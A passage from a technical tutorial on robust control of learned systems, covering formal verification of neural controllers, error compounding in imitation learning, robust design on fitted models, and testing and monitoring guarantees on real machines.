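and that the designer wants to prove that a boat within 1 m of the buoy stays there. The program works as follows:

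1. It takes the condition as one function built from simple operations. The inputs are the state and the disturbance, each confined to an interval. The program treats w as one more input, so a proof covers every combination of x and w in the box.
2. It searches for a counterexample by following the function's gradient from many starting points. If it finds one, it stops.
3. It encloses each activation between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies below (x + 1)/2 and above ax, where a is any number from 0 to 1. ReLU(−x) has similar lines.
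4. It works backwards from the output, replacing each activation with whichever line keeps the bound valid. With a = 1/2 for both neurons, this gives −x − 0.6 ≤ u ≤ −x + 0.4. The bounds on x(next) are then linear in x and w, so their extremes lie at the corners of the box. They prove that the boat stays within 1 m for currents up to 0.4 m/s.
5. It adjusts the slopes a to tighten the bound. (This is the "alpha" in the name.) With a = 1, the proof covers currents up to 0.8 m/s, which is the true limit.
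6. If the result is still inconclusive, it cuts the box in two and treats each half separately. The lines fit more closely on smaller boxes. The program continues until it has proved the condition on every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time.

A useful rule for the last step is to cut each box along the input with the largest product of slope and width. The program can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

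### A fixed limit or a graded condition

The proof above is brittle beyond 0.8 m/s. The same program can instead check a graded condition. With V = x², the two-neuron boat satisfies

V(next) − V ≤ −0.08V + 0.13w².

This is a step-by-step version of the ISS-Lyapunov condition. Applying it repeatedly gives, after k updates,

V ≤ 0.92^k V(0) + (0.13/0.08) max w²,

so the boat settles within 1.27 times the largest current. The true factor is 1.25.

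Here the program has to cut the box because the straight-line bounds for the whole box are too loose. At x = 0 and w = 0 the network's output u is zero, but the bounds allow it to be 0.4, which would make V rise. After a cut at x = 0, each neuron is linear on each half, so the bounds on u are exact. Further cuts tighten the bounds on the squared terms.

The graded proof still covers only a limited range of disturbances, because the program checks only a bounded box. A theorem in Li, Zhong and colleagues' tutorial guarantees that the state stays in the region V ≤ ρ if the disturbance term, divided by the decay fraction, is at most ρ. For ρ = 1, this allows currents up to 0.78 m/s. The same proof gives a smaller bound for weaker currents.

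A designer who can only prove conditions for a fixed limit can repeat the proof at several limits. For the two-neuron boat starting at the buoy, limits of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 m/s give certified distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m. The certified distance rises in steps, so a current of 0.3 m/s gets the 0.5 m bound from the 0.4 m/s proof, while the graded proof gives 0.38 m. Each limit may also need its own Lyapunov function.

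Researchers have also trained Lyapunov functions for incremental ISS, which compares two trajectories of the same system. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) trains a neural network as this function from data and illustrates it with a DC motor run at input voltages of 0.17 and 0.18. It leaves controller design to future work.

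### Six systems with a fixed disturbance limit

In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train a controller and a Lyapunov function V for a disturbance limit known in advance. V must decrease under every allowed disturbance except in a small ball around the equilibrium, so the state ends up near the equilibrium but need not reach it. The table gives their results for two-layer Lyapunov networks. The times show how long one graphics processor took to check that V decreases, which is usually the slowest part of the proof.

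| System | States | Disturbance limit | Certified share of the states considered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | torque of 0.1 N·m, plus friction | 72% | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | turning rate of 0.1 rad/s | 62% | 1.9 s |
| Abstract third-order system | 3 | 0.1 | 40% | 1.3 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | friction of about 0.02 N | 5.4% | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | wind acceleration of 0.003 m/s² | – | 8.4 min |
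| Robot arm | 8 | force of 0.025 N | – | 9.5 h |

Each percentage is relative to a box that the designers chose for that system, so the percentages can be used to compare controllers on the same system but not to rank the systems. For the third-order system, the region certified for a linear-quadratic regulator covers 0.12% of the box.

The disturbance limits for the larger systems are very small. An acceleration of 0.003 m/s² is about 0.03% of gravity, far less than an ordinary breeze would cause. Repeating the check at ten limits to trace a curve would take seconds for the pendulum, but about four days for the arm if each run took as long as the one in the table.

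### A pendulum with a gain bound

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, prove a guarantee that scales in proportion to the disturbance and holds within a stated range. They simulate a pendulum with two states, controlled by a recurrent network (one with memory) that has two more. The motor can supply up to 0.75 N·m, barely more than gravity's largest torque, and the disturbance can reach a tenth of that. They prove that the state never leaves a certified region and that the energy gain from the disturbance to the pendulum's angle and speed is at most 100.

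A second test replaces the disturbance with a model error of up to 25% in the motor's effect. The verifier treats this error, like the disturbance, as an extra input, equal to 0.25 times the command times an unknown number between −1 and 1. The table gives the areas of the certified regions in the plane of angle and speed (in rad·rad/s), with total computing times in brackets.

| Method | Gain of at most 100 | Stable under 25% model error |
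|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality with sector bounds | 0.16 (2 s) | 0.80 (2 s) |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, same controller and Lyapunov function | 8.2 (9 min) | 6.0 (21 min) |
| Lyapunov function trained further | 10.8 (36 min) | 7.1 (106 min) |
| Controller and Lyapunov function trained further | 12.5 (32 min) | 8.1 (115 min) |

The first two rows differ only in the method of proof, yet the certified area for the gain bound is 51 times as large in the second. The matrix inequality uses sectors to bound the activations, the sine in gravity's torque and the motor's limit, and each sector allows behaviour that cannot occur.

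Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak also measure how much conservatism remains. After they trained both networks, a search for counterexamples found none in a region of area 13.1, and the verifier certified a region of area 12.5, so even a perfect verifier could add little to the certified area with that Lyapunov function.

The gain bound is loose. Under a steady disturbance at the limit, it allows a long-run root-mean-square state of 7.5, in units that mix radians and radians per second, while half a turn is only 3.1 radians. The guarantee that the state stays in the certified region is probably more useful.

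### Building the bound into the network

Both approaches so far may reject a controller after training. The alternative is to design the network so that it satisfies the bound whatever values its trainable parameters take. In a Lipschitz network, for example, the designer can divide each layer's weights by their largest amplification, so that no layer magnifies a change, and then scale the whole network to the chosen Lipschitz constant. Wei and colleagues use such networks for both V and the controller. The bound does not prove stability by itself, but it limits how sharply V can curve, which makes the later check faster.

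A recurrent equilibrium network is a linear system in feedback with a layer of activations. It has memory, so it can represent a controller that reacts to past measurements. Its parameters can guarantee that the network is contracting, meaning its internal states converge from different starting points under the same input, and that its Lipschitz constant stays below a chosen value. Ordinary gradient descent can train it without a projection step. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) presents these networks for flight control and calls such Lipschitz bounds essential when the model is inexact.

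A well-behaved network can still destabilise a plant. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this by starting from a controller that already stabilises the plant and giving the network only the "surprise", the difference between the measurements and a model's prediction. The network's output is added to the controller's command.

For the boat, let u = −x + q, where q is the network's output. If the model is exact and the measurements reveal the rate of change of x, the surprise equals the current w, whatever the network does. A network with a gain of at most g then keeps |q| within g max |w|, and the boat settles within (1 + g) max |w|. This bound holds however the network is trained, but it may be far from the actual motion. With g = 1, the bound is twice the largest current, although a network that learned q = −w would cancel the current completely.

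Barbara and colleagues prove that a contracting, Lipschitz network gives a contracting, Lipschitz closed loop when the plant is nonlinear or when the controller measures only part of the state. For certain classes of nonlinear plants, the structure also covers every closed loop with these properties. If the model is wrong, the surprise depends partly on the network's own output, which creates a feedback loop, so the designer needs a small-gain test using g and the size of the model error.

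### What the proofs still assume

All these proofs apply to a model of the plant. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak verify a pendulum model that advances in 0.01-second steps, which only approximates continuous motion. Hu and colleagues identify the plant from data, but assume that its equations combine functions from a known list. A designer can sometimes count model error as part of the disturbance, as the next section explains, but needs a trustworthy bound on that error.

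Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak use samples to find a box around the certified region and then widen it slightly. They also assume that this box contains the whole region, and the program would not have checked any part that lay outside it. Their check leaves out a small neighbourhood of the resting point, because the inequalities there have almost no slack. Hu and colleagues cover that neighbourhood with a separate proof based on a linear approximation.

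Computers normally round each result, so a bound of 0.0000001 above zero proves little unless the program also accounts for rounding. Wei and colleagues' algorithm can accept a condition that fails by up to one millionth. For the quadrotor and the arm, V must decrease at a rate of one millionth of |x|, so a run that relied on this tolerance to finish would not strictly prove that V falls where |x| is below 1. The device that runs the controller may also round differently from the verifier, and a designer can treat that difference as a small actuator error.

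### Training controllers that are easier to verify

Splitting boxes takes much more computation as states are added. In Wei and colleagues' worst-case analysis, making the tolerance ten times finer can require 10ⁿ times as many boxes for n states if the program uses only a Lipschitz constant. A bound on curvature reduces this factor to 10^(n/2), which still grows exponentially. For eight states, the factor falls from 100 million to 10,000. They regard very large systems, such as networks of many machines, as an open problem.

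Designers can instead train networks to be easier to verify. The verifier's bounds are differentiable, so training can improve the proved bound directly instead of correcting sampled violations. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that a quadrotor model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Wei and colleagues cut the verification time for the arm from 9.5 to 5.1 hours by halving the Lipschitz constant of V. They warn that a smaller constant also makes V flatter, so at a fixed tolerance some of the speedup comes from lower relative precision.

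Training for a larger certified region can make verification slower. In Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak's gain test, training both networks enlarged the certified area by half but lengthened verification from 9 to 26 minutes.

One extra state could also more than cancel a fivefold saving. Wei and colleagues' verification took 68 times as long for the eight-state arm as for the six-state quadrotor, or about eight times as long per added state. This rate is only a rough guide because the machines are different.

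## Treating the error of a learned policy or model as a disturbance

The proofs in the previous section compare a network with a model of the plant. A robot that learns by copying a person may have no such model, and when engineers do have one, they may have fitted it to data that cover only part of what the plant can do. In both cases, an engineer using robust control bounds the learning error, finds where it enters the loop, and uses the loop's gain to turn that bound into a bound on the loss.

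### Errors that fade and errors that compound

A policy, or controller, is a rule that picks an action from the state. In imitation learning, an expert performs a task and a program fits a policy to the recorded states and actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats this as ordinary curve fitting. The policy error at a state is the difference between the learner's action and the expert's. This error enters the loop at the plant's input, as an actuator error would.

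Suppose that the gap between the learner's trajectory and the expert's starts at zero and follows

next gap = a × (present gap) + e,

where the policy error e is 0.01 at every step. If a = 0.9, the gap settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, and halving e halves it. If a = 1.1, the gap exceeds 1 after 26 steps, and halving e only delays this to step 32. This growth is the compounding error problem.

### Whose loop has to be stable

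Incremental ISS, which bounds the distance between two trajectories, rules out the second case. But the expert's loop and the learner's loop are different systems, and it matters which one is incrementally ISS.

The learner follows the trajectory that the expert's closed loop would follow with the policy error as a disturbance. If the expert's closed loop is incrementally ISS, its gain and the largest policy error bound how far the learner's trajectory can be from the expert's. However, the bound requires the error at the states the learner visits, and the demonstrations contain only states the expert visited.

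The argument also works with the expert and learner swapped. The expert's trajectory is what the learner's loop would produce if each of the learner's actions were corrected to match the expert's. That correction is the policy error at the expert's states, which training does measure. So if the learner's loop is incrementally ISS, a small error on the expert's states guarantees a small gap between the two trajectories.

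Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove a version of this. Suppose that a disturbance to the learner's loop is amplified at most C times and then fades by a factor ρ per step, and that the policy has Lipschitz constant L. For costs that change no faster than the state and action do, the learner's extra cost is at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × (total expected error on the expert's states).

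With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the multiplier is 30, however long the task lasts.

Engineers who know the plant can restrict training to policies that stabilise it. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) does this by adding a stability condition to the training problem, and certifies that the resulting loop is stable near its resting point. Without such a condition, stability seems uncommon. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested imitation-trained policies on three sets of simulated robot tasks. In one setting, it found only 3 to 88 clearly stable moments per task and hundreds that were not.

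### Why the expert's stability does not carry over

Simchowitz and colleagues construct two plants that make the difficulty concrete. With one choice of their parameter, the first is

x₁(next) = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁

x₂(next) = −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂,

and the second is

x₁(next) = −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁

x₂(next) = 0.2x₂ + u₂.

Both plants are stable without any control. The first plant's expert uses u₁ = −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0.6x₁. The second plant's expert uses u₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. Each expert brings x₁ to zero in one step and shrinks x₂ by a factor of five.

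Suppose that every demonstration starts with x₁ = 0. Then x₁ stays at zero, and the recorded inputs are the same for both plants, with u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. A learner that fits them perfectly still has to choose how u₁ responds to x₁. If it uses u₁ = kx₁ − 0.6x₂, each step multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + k in the first plant and by −0.9 + k in the second. No k makes both factors smaller than 1 in magnitude. The best compromise, k = −0.25, gives 1.15 and −1.15, so in either plant an error of 0.01 in x₁ exceeds 1 in magnitude after 33 steps.

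Applying no control would have been safe in both plants. The first plant is stable without control only because x₂ counteracts x₁, and the demonstrated action −0.6x₂ cancels that effect. The learner copies the cancellation but omits the −1.4x₁ term that makes it safe.

### What the lower bounds rule out

A learner could copy these linear experts exactly on the demonstrated states, so there would be no initial error to amplify. The full construction therefore adds a second region where the expert follows an unknown curved function. The learner can only approximate this function from n demonstrations, and its error there becomes the initial error in x₁. The dynamics and experts are smooth and deterministic, and the learner does not know the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues prove four lower bounds on the error when the policy runs for H steps:

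- Theorem 1 applies even if the plant is exponentially incrementally ISS both on its own and with the expert in control. It covers every learner that returns a smooth policy without memory, whose randomness (if any) does not depend on the state. For some plant in the family, the error is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling set by how sharply the policy may bend. At H = 100, 1.05^H is about 130.
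- Theorem 2 shows that errors of this size occur with at least a fixed probability, so rare disasters do not account for the result.
- Theorem 3 allows randomness that depends on the state. The growth may stop earlier, but the error still shrinks more slowly than the training error as demonstrations accumulate. This result uses a measure of cost that gives more weight to rare large errors.
- Theorem 4 allows plants that are unstable without control. The factor becomes 2^H, again up to a ceiling, and no restriction on the policy remains. Memory, randomness and abrupt switching don't help if the plant has enough state variables.

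These results hold for any method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning with a known cost. They concern the worst plant in a family, so a typical robot task may not behave this way.

In a simulation of the construction from Theorem 1, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its performance in operation worsened. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because the plant is stable without control.

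The problem is milder when actions come from a finite list, such as chess moves, because a learner can often match the expert exactly. Earlier work showed that the total error in this case grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. With continuous actions, a learner can come very close to the expert everywhere but will almost never match it exactly.

### Showing the learner how to recover

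Theorem 5 avoids this problem by assuming that the expert's states spread smoothly over a region instead of lying on a thin line. Behaviour cloning then keeps the error within a multiple of H times the training error, plus a term for states near the region's edge. The expert's closed loop must be incrementally ISS, but the plant may be unstable on its own. In the two-plant example, demonstrations with x₁ away from zero would show whether the expert responds with −1.4x₁ or 0.9x₁.

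An expert who performs well rarely strays, so engineers may have to create this spread. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's actions as the plant executes them, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the plant off course, and the records show how the expert brings it back. They prove that, for smooth plants and policies, the total squared gap is then at most a multiple of the task's length times the squared training error.

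They also prove that some of the demonstrations should stay free of noise, because with only noisy ones, an error can remain however much data the learner has. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the policy. With the intended actions, noise injection matched DAgger without needing a second round with the expert. DAgger needs that round because it lets the learner act and then asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached.

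*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) compares two ways to train a controller for an unstable plasma, behaviour cloning and training on the learner's own states. The error can grow exponentially with time under behaviour cloning, but at most polynomially under the second method.

### Letting stable hardware absorb the errors

Many robot policies predict a chunk of several actions and execute them without measuring the state in between. Control engineers usually avoid this because it gives up feedback. But if the plant is stable on its own, past errors fade during the chunk, before the policy can react to them wrongly. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the total squared gap is at most a constant times the squared training error, for tasks of any length. They assume the predicted actions would stabilise some imagined plant, which need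 not resemble the real one.

In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate. Predicting long sequences but executing only the first action did not have the same effect. On HalfCheetah, which is unstable without feedback, chunking performed very badly.

The tool-hanging robot is stable in this sense because the policy commands positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, build a guarantee on such controllers. Their learner predicts a sequence of small feedback rules of the form

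u = ū + K(x − x̄),

where x̄ and ū are a demonstrated state and action, and K steers the plant back towards the demonstrated path. The rules must make the loop incrementally ISS near each demonstration, with a gain that is a constant.

Human demonstrators may pass an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next, so the learner has to reproduce a distribution of behaviour. The guarantee therefore bounds the probability that the learner is more than a distance ε from a matching expert trajectory at any given time. This bound grows at most linearly with the number of chunks. The guarantee also requires that nearby observations lead to similar distributions of feedback rules. Block and colleagues ensure this by adding noise to the observations in training and when the robot runs.

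On a simulated quadrotor, a policy trained on one demonstration with feedback rules outperformed one trained on ten demonstrations of plain actions, but its results varied widely between training runs. In three simulated manipulation tasks, performance fell as the noise level rose when noise was added only during training. Adding noise during operation as well recovered much of the loss.

K provides the stability in this guarantee, and calculating K requires a reasonably accurate, smooth model of the plant. Block and colleagues describe contact, such as a hand touching an object, as an outstanding challenge.

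### Lipschitz policies

Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, start from the expert's loop instead, and so need a bound on the policy error wherever the learner may go. They get it by limiting the policy's Lipschitz constant to a chosen value α. If the expert's constant is α* and the nearest demonstrated state is a distance d away, the policy error is at most

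(error at the demonstrated state) + (α + α*)d.

A sensor error of up to ζ can change the learner's action by another αζ. Let ε be the largest policy error in a ball of radius r around the resting point, q the factor by which the expert's loop shrinks the state at each step, and ℓ the plant's sensitivity to its input. Then

|x(next)| ≤ q|x| + ℓ(ε + αζ).

If ε + αζ is at most (1 − q)r/ℓ, the state cannot leave the ball, so the error bound stays valid. The state then settles within ℓ(ε + αζ)/(1 − q). With q = 0.9, ℓ = 1, ε = 0.01 and no sensor error, this is 0.1, as in the first example. This distance is proportional to the combined error ε + αζ, and the guarantee holds for combined errors up to 0.2 when r = 2 and q and ℓ are unchanged.

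For a vehicle with four state variables and r = 2, covering the ball so that every point is within 0.1 of a demonstrated state takes at least 160,000 such states. With eight variables, the minimum rises to about 26 billion.

Al Makdah and colleagues tested the method on such a simulated vehicle, using a linear-quadratic regulator with a Lipschitz constant of 0.51 as the expert. With α = 1, the learner copied the expert exactly, and its tracking worsened under sensor errors of up to 0.5. With α = 0.1, it tracked less accurately without sensor errors, but the same errors hardly affected its tracking. A simulated wheeled robot showed the same tradeoff. Raising α further once it exceeds the expert's constant makes no difference, because the learner already matches the expert.

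### Average error and worst-case error

These guarantees need either a stable learner's loop or a bound on the error at every state the learner visits. Training usually minimises an average error over the demonstrations, which ensures neither. A policy that is perfect at 99% of the demonstrated states and wrong by 1 at the rest has an average error of 0.01, but the loop may steer the plant into the 1% of states where the policy is wrong and keep it there. Even zero error on all the demonstrations proves little about other states, as the two plants showed.

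Collecting data at the learner's own states solves only part of the problem. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* notes that its training loss limits the error averaged over space, while the plasma responds to the largest error at any point. The paper assumes that the learned control field is Lipschitz, so a small average error rules out a tall, narrow spike in the error.

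When a bound on the peak error is derived from the average error, the resulting guarantee tightens as the average falls, but much less than proportionally. Suppose that the error depends on one variable that runs around a ring of length 1, and that the error's slope is at most 1. A spike of height h then contributes at least 2h³/3 to the mean squared error, so a root-mean-square error of 0.01 allows a peak of up to 0.053. Cutting the root-mean-square error tenfold lowers the allowed peak only 4.6-fold, or about 1.6-fold if the error depends on eight variables.

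### Designing on a model fitted to data

Engineers can also learn the plant instead of the policy. They run experiments, fit a model, bound its error, and give both the model and the bound to a robust design method. In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017), Dean, Mania and colleagues did this for linear plants with unknown matrices. They showed that the extra quadratic cost is at most proportional to the model error, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of experiments.

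For example, suppose a plant has one state and follows x(next) = ax + u + w, where a is unknown and w is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In each experiment, the engineer starts the plant at x = 1 with u = 0 and records the next state, which is a + w. The average of n results has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and the range within two standard errors of that average contains a in about 95% of cases.

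Suppose the estimate of a is 1. The linear-quadratic regulator for that value, with equal weight on x² and u², is u = −0.618x. The table compares its cost at the worst true a in the range with the cost of the best controller for that a.

| Experiments | Range of a | Worst-case extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 ± 0.05 | 0.35% |
| 100 | 1 ± 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 25 | 1 ± 0.2 | 7% |
| 4 | 1 ± 0.5 | 137% |
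| 2 | 1 ± 0.71 | no bound |

With only two experiments, a could exceed 1.618, which would make the loop unstable. The robust choice u = −x keeps the plant stable for every a between 0 and 2, but its control cost is 24% higher than the regulator's if the estimate is correct. Dean, Mania and colleagues likewise found in simulations that their robust method could stabilise a plant when designs that ignored the model error failed with the same amount of data.

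For small errors, the extra cost in the table grows roughly with the square of the error, because the cost curve is flat near its minimum. Mania, Tu and Recht proved this for linear-quadratic control in general in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019). With enough data, an engineer can therefore treat the fitted model as exact and lose very little. Robust design matters most when data are scarce. Simchowitz and Foster showed in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) that a controller that keeps learning while it runs achieves nearly the best possible total cost by refitting the model and adding random noise to the control.

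All three results rely on linearity. An error in a changes the model's prediction in proportion to x, so experiments near x = 1 also bound the error at x = 10. With a nonlinear plant, experiments in one range may not bound the error outside it. For example, a pendulum model that treats gravity's pull as proportional to the angle is accurate to about 0.5% up to 10°, but overstates the pull by 57% at 90°. A controller designed on this model may swing the pendulum well beyond the angles in the data. To use a small error bound from those data, the engineer must also prove that the loop stays within the range the data cover, as Al Makdah and colleagues do with their ball.

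## Testing the guarantee on the real system and watching it in operation

A proof about a model applies to a machine only if the machine's errors stay within the bounds assumed in the proof. Engineers check this before delivery, both in simulation and on the machine itself, and some systems keep checking while they run.

### Simulating the computed worst case

NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025) suggests putting the destabilising error from a margin calculation into a detailed nonlinear simulation, which can include features that the linear analysis omits, such as actuator limits and friction. For the faster of the two controllers compared in the section on the H-infinity norm, the error is

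Δ(s) = (−0.704s + 0.202)/(s + 0.288).

An engineer can multiply this error by a factor and raise the factor from 0 to 1. The linear analysis predicts that oscillations die away when the factor is below 1 and persist at 1, with a frequency of 199 rad/s. If they already persist at 0.6, some feature of the detailed model, perhaps a delay, has reduced the margin by 40%.

### Measuring margins while the loop runs

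Cutting the loop open to measure L directly could destroy a real aircraft. Engineers instead add a small test signal d to the controller's command u and record v = u + d, the signal that reaches the plant. Since u = −Lv, a sine-wave test at each frequency gives

L = −u/v and S = v/d.

Suppose the boat receives a test signal of 0.1 m/s at 1 rad/s. Both u and v then have an amplitude of 0.071 m/s, so |L| is 1 and the Nyquist curve crosses the unit circle at this frequency. The two signals are a quarter of a cycle apart, which gives the phase margin of 90°. If a plant has several inputs, engineers inject a signal into each in turn and record the responses at every input. They need all these responses to compute a joint margin, which single-channel tests would miss on the spinning satellite.

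The method works best near the crossing. At 100 rad/s the boat's u shrinks to 0.001 m/s, which sensor noise may hide. A larger test signal would help, but it could push the actuators to their limits, which would change the loop under test.

### The margins that flight control requires

The US Air Force's 1975 specification for flight control systems, MIL-F-9490D, set margins according to airspeed and the frequency of each mode of motion. These modes include aeroelastic modes, which are vibrations in which the bending structure and the airflow affect each other. *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-9490D* (Townsend and Raymond, 1975) reproduces the margins.

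| Frequency of the mode | Normal operating speeds | Limit airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.06 Hz | ±4.5 dB, ±30° | ±3 dB, ±20° |
| 0.06 Hz to the first aeroelastic mode | ±6 dB, ±45° | ±4.5 dB, ±30° |
| above the first aeroelastic mode | ±8 dB, ±60° | ±6 dB, ±45° |

The lower gain limit matters because an airframe that is unstable without control can become unstable if the gain falls, as well as if it rises. At 15% above the limit airspeed, the aircraft only had to be stable with its nominal gain and phase. The margins had to hold for the worst mass distribution and external load, but engineers varied only one feedback path at a time.

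Townsend and Raymond give three reasons for requiring margins: the model and its data contain errors, the aircraft changes with weather, manufacturing tolerances and wear, and maintenance crews make mistakes in calibration and installation. Engineers can correct most low-frequency modelling errors during ground or flight tests, which may be why the table demands less at low frequencies. With the buyer's approval, a manufacturer could derive its own margins from the expected variations, but they had to be at least half of those in the table.

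Flight tests could not confirm the whole table. As engineers raise the gain, a low-frequency mode normally becomes unstable first, so they cannot measure the margins of the faster modes. Townsend and Raymond therefore expected most manufacturers to show compliance by analysis. The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) replaced the specification but is inactive for new designs, which use the industry standard SAE-AS94900.

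### Raising the disturbance in steps

A graded guarantee predicts a curve, so a test should check several points on it. For errors in gain and phase, an engineer can have the software move the loop gradually towards the computed destabilising change. A fraction t of the way there, the loop should amplify disturbances at the critical frequency by 1/(1 − t) times the nominal amount. The reciprocal of this factor falls linearly with t and reaches zero at the margin, so the engineer can estimate the true margin by extrapolation, without reaching it. If the measured factor at t = 0.25 is 1.5 instead of the predicted 1.33, the line reaches zero at t = 0.75, so the real margin is a quarter smaller than the computed one.

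Outside disturbances need a separate test, because a response can follow the predicted line exactly until control fails. Suppose a flow carries the boat away from the buoy at a speed in m/s equal to half its distance from the buoy in metres, and the thruster can supply at most 1 m/s. With u = −1.5x, the boat again follows dx/dt = −x + w while the thruster stays within its limit. Starting at the buoy, the boat behaves as follows.

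| Current (m/s) | Predicted distance | Actual distance | Thrust in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 m | grows without limit | 100% |

At 0.7 m/s the thruster reaches its limit after about three seconds, and ten seconds later the boat is more than 10 metres away. Engineers could anticipate this from the thrust in the first three tests, but not from the distances. They therefore need to record how much of each actuator's range a test uses, as well as how the system responds.

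A response above the predicted bound shows that some assumption is wrong, but a response below it is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because the test may have missed the worst disturbance. For example, a test with equal errors in both gains would not reveal the spinning satellite's weakness.

### Estimating the disturbance during operation

The boat's computer can estimate the current by comparing its measured speed with its command:

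estimated w = (change in x)/(time elapsed) − u.

If each position reading may be off by 1 cm, an estimate over 0.1 seconds may be off by 0.2 m/s, which is more than the currents in most of the examples for this boat. Over one second the error is at most 0.02 m/s, but the estimate arrives later and averages out brief surges.

This estimate also includes model error. If the thruster loses half its thrust in a current of 0.1 m/s, the boat settles 0.2 m from the buoy and the computer estimates a current of 0.2 m/s. The boat's bound remains valid with the estimate in place of w, because dx/dt equals −x plus the estimate, whatever the cause. But the computer can only estimate past disturbances, so a guarantee about the next second needs an assumption about how quickly disturbances can change.

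### Taking over when the model stops fitting

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, built a monitor for a quadrotor that learns to fly. A separate safety controller can keep the quadrotor inside a certain region as long as the disturbance stays within assumed bounds, and it takes over when the quadrotor nears the edge of that region. The monitor also switches to the safety controller when recent measurements cast doubt on those bounds.

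The method treats the disturbance as an unknown function of altitude and vertical speed. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of unknown functions, estimates its mean and standard deviation in each state. The safety calculation uses the range that should contain the disturbance with 95% probability. As new measurements shift the estimate, a monitor recalculates the probability that the true value lies in the old range. If the standard deviation stays the same, this probability falls from 95% to 83% when the mean moves by one standard deviation, and to 48% when it moves by two. The safety controller takes over if the probability falls below a chosen threshold. This check is much faster than recalculating the safe region, which took about two seconds in one test.

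In that test, the quadrotor computed its first learned safe region from only 10 seconds of data, and the region was too large. The monitor stopped the vehicle from approaching the ground until a second calculation, based on 20 seconds of data, corrected the error.

In another test, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan that their safety calculation had not accounted for. They had allowed for vertical disturbances of up to 2 m/s², but the fan blew mainly sideways, and the quadrotor's corrections to hold its position disturbed its vertical motion. The quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground without the monitor, but stayed away from the affected area when the monitor was on.

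The fan's effect grew as the quadrotor descended, so the monitor detected it before the vehicle reached the strongest airflow. The monitor would have given less warning of a disturbance that appeared at full strength. The faster version of the monitor, used in flight, checks only the current state and does not guarantee safety along the rest of the path. A stronger version checks many states together, but available numerical methods could handle only about 25 at a time.

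### Certifying a smaller margin with e-values

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) presents a method for safety filters based on barrier functions that starts with a cautious margin and reduces it as evidence accumulates. At each step, the filter predicts the next value of the barrier function and requires this prediction to exceed the usual limit by a margin c. If the true value then falls below the prediction by at most c, the step satisfies the barrier condition.

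The method needs a fallback margin, known in advance, that is larger than any possible shortfall and still leaves the filter at least one allowed command in every state. The computer then tests several smaller margins at once. For each smaller margin c, it tries to reject the hypothesis that the risk of a shortfall larger than c has been at least α at every step so far.

An e-value is a score for the evidence against a hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. In one example, α is 10% and the score starts at 1. Each step multiplies the score by 1.05 if the shortfall stays within the margin and by 0.55 if it does not. If the risk is 10% or more, these factors average at most 1, and the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The computer can check the score after every step and certify the margin as soon as the score reaches 20. An ordinary 5% significance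 test, repeated after every step, would eventually reject a true hypothesis. Certification takes at least 62 steps, and each shortfall that exceeds the margin adds about 13 more.

The certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some earlier step. In an example with simulated stock losses, the test certified a margin on day 725, but the risk later rose above the limit again. Before using a margin, the computer therefore bounds how much the risk could have risen since the test, given how far the state, the command and the distribution of disturbances may have changed. If the risk could now exceed a higher limit, α₀, the computer returns to a larger certified margin or to the fallback. It also starts new tests regularly.

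The table gives results from simulations of a robot in a maze, with α₀ = 30% and 200 runs per method. Quantile tracking is an existing method designed to keep the long-run frequency of larger shortfalls at 30%.

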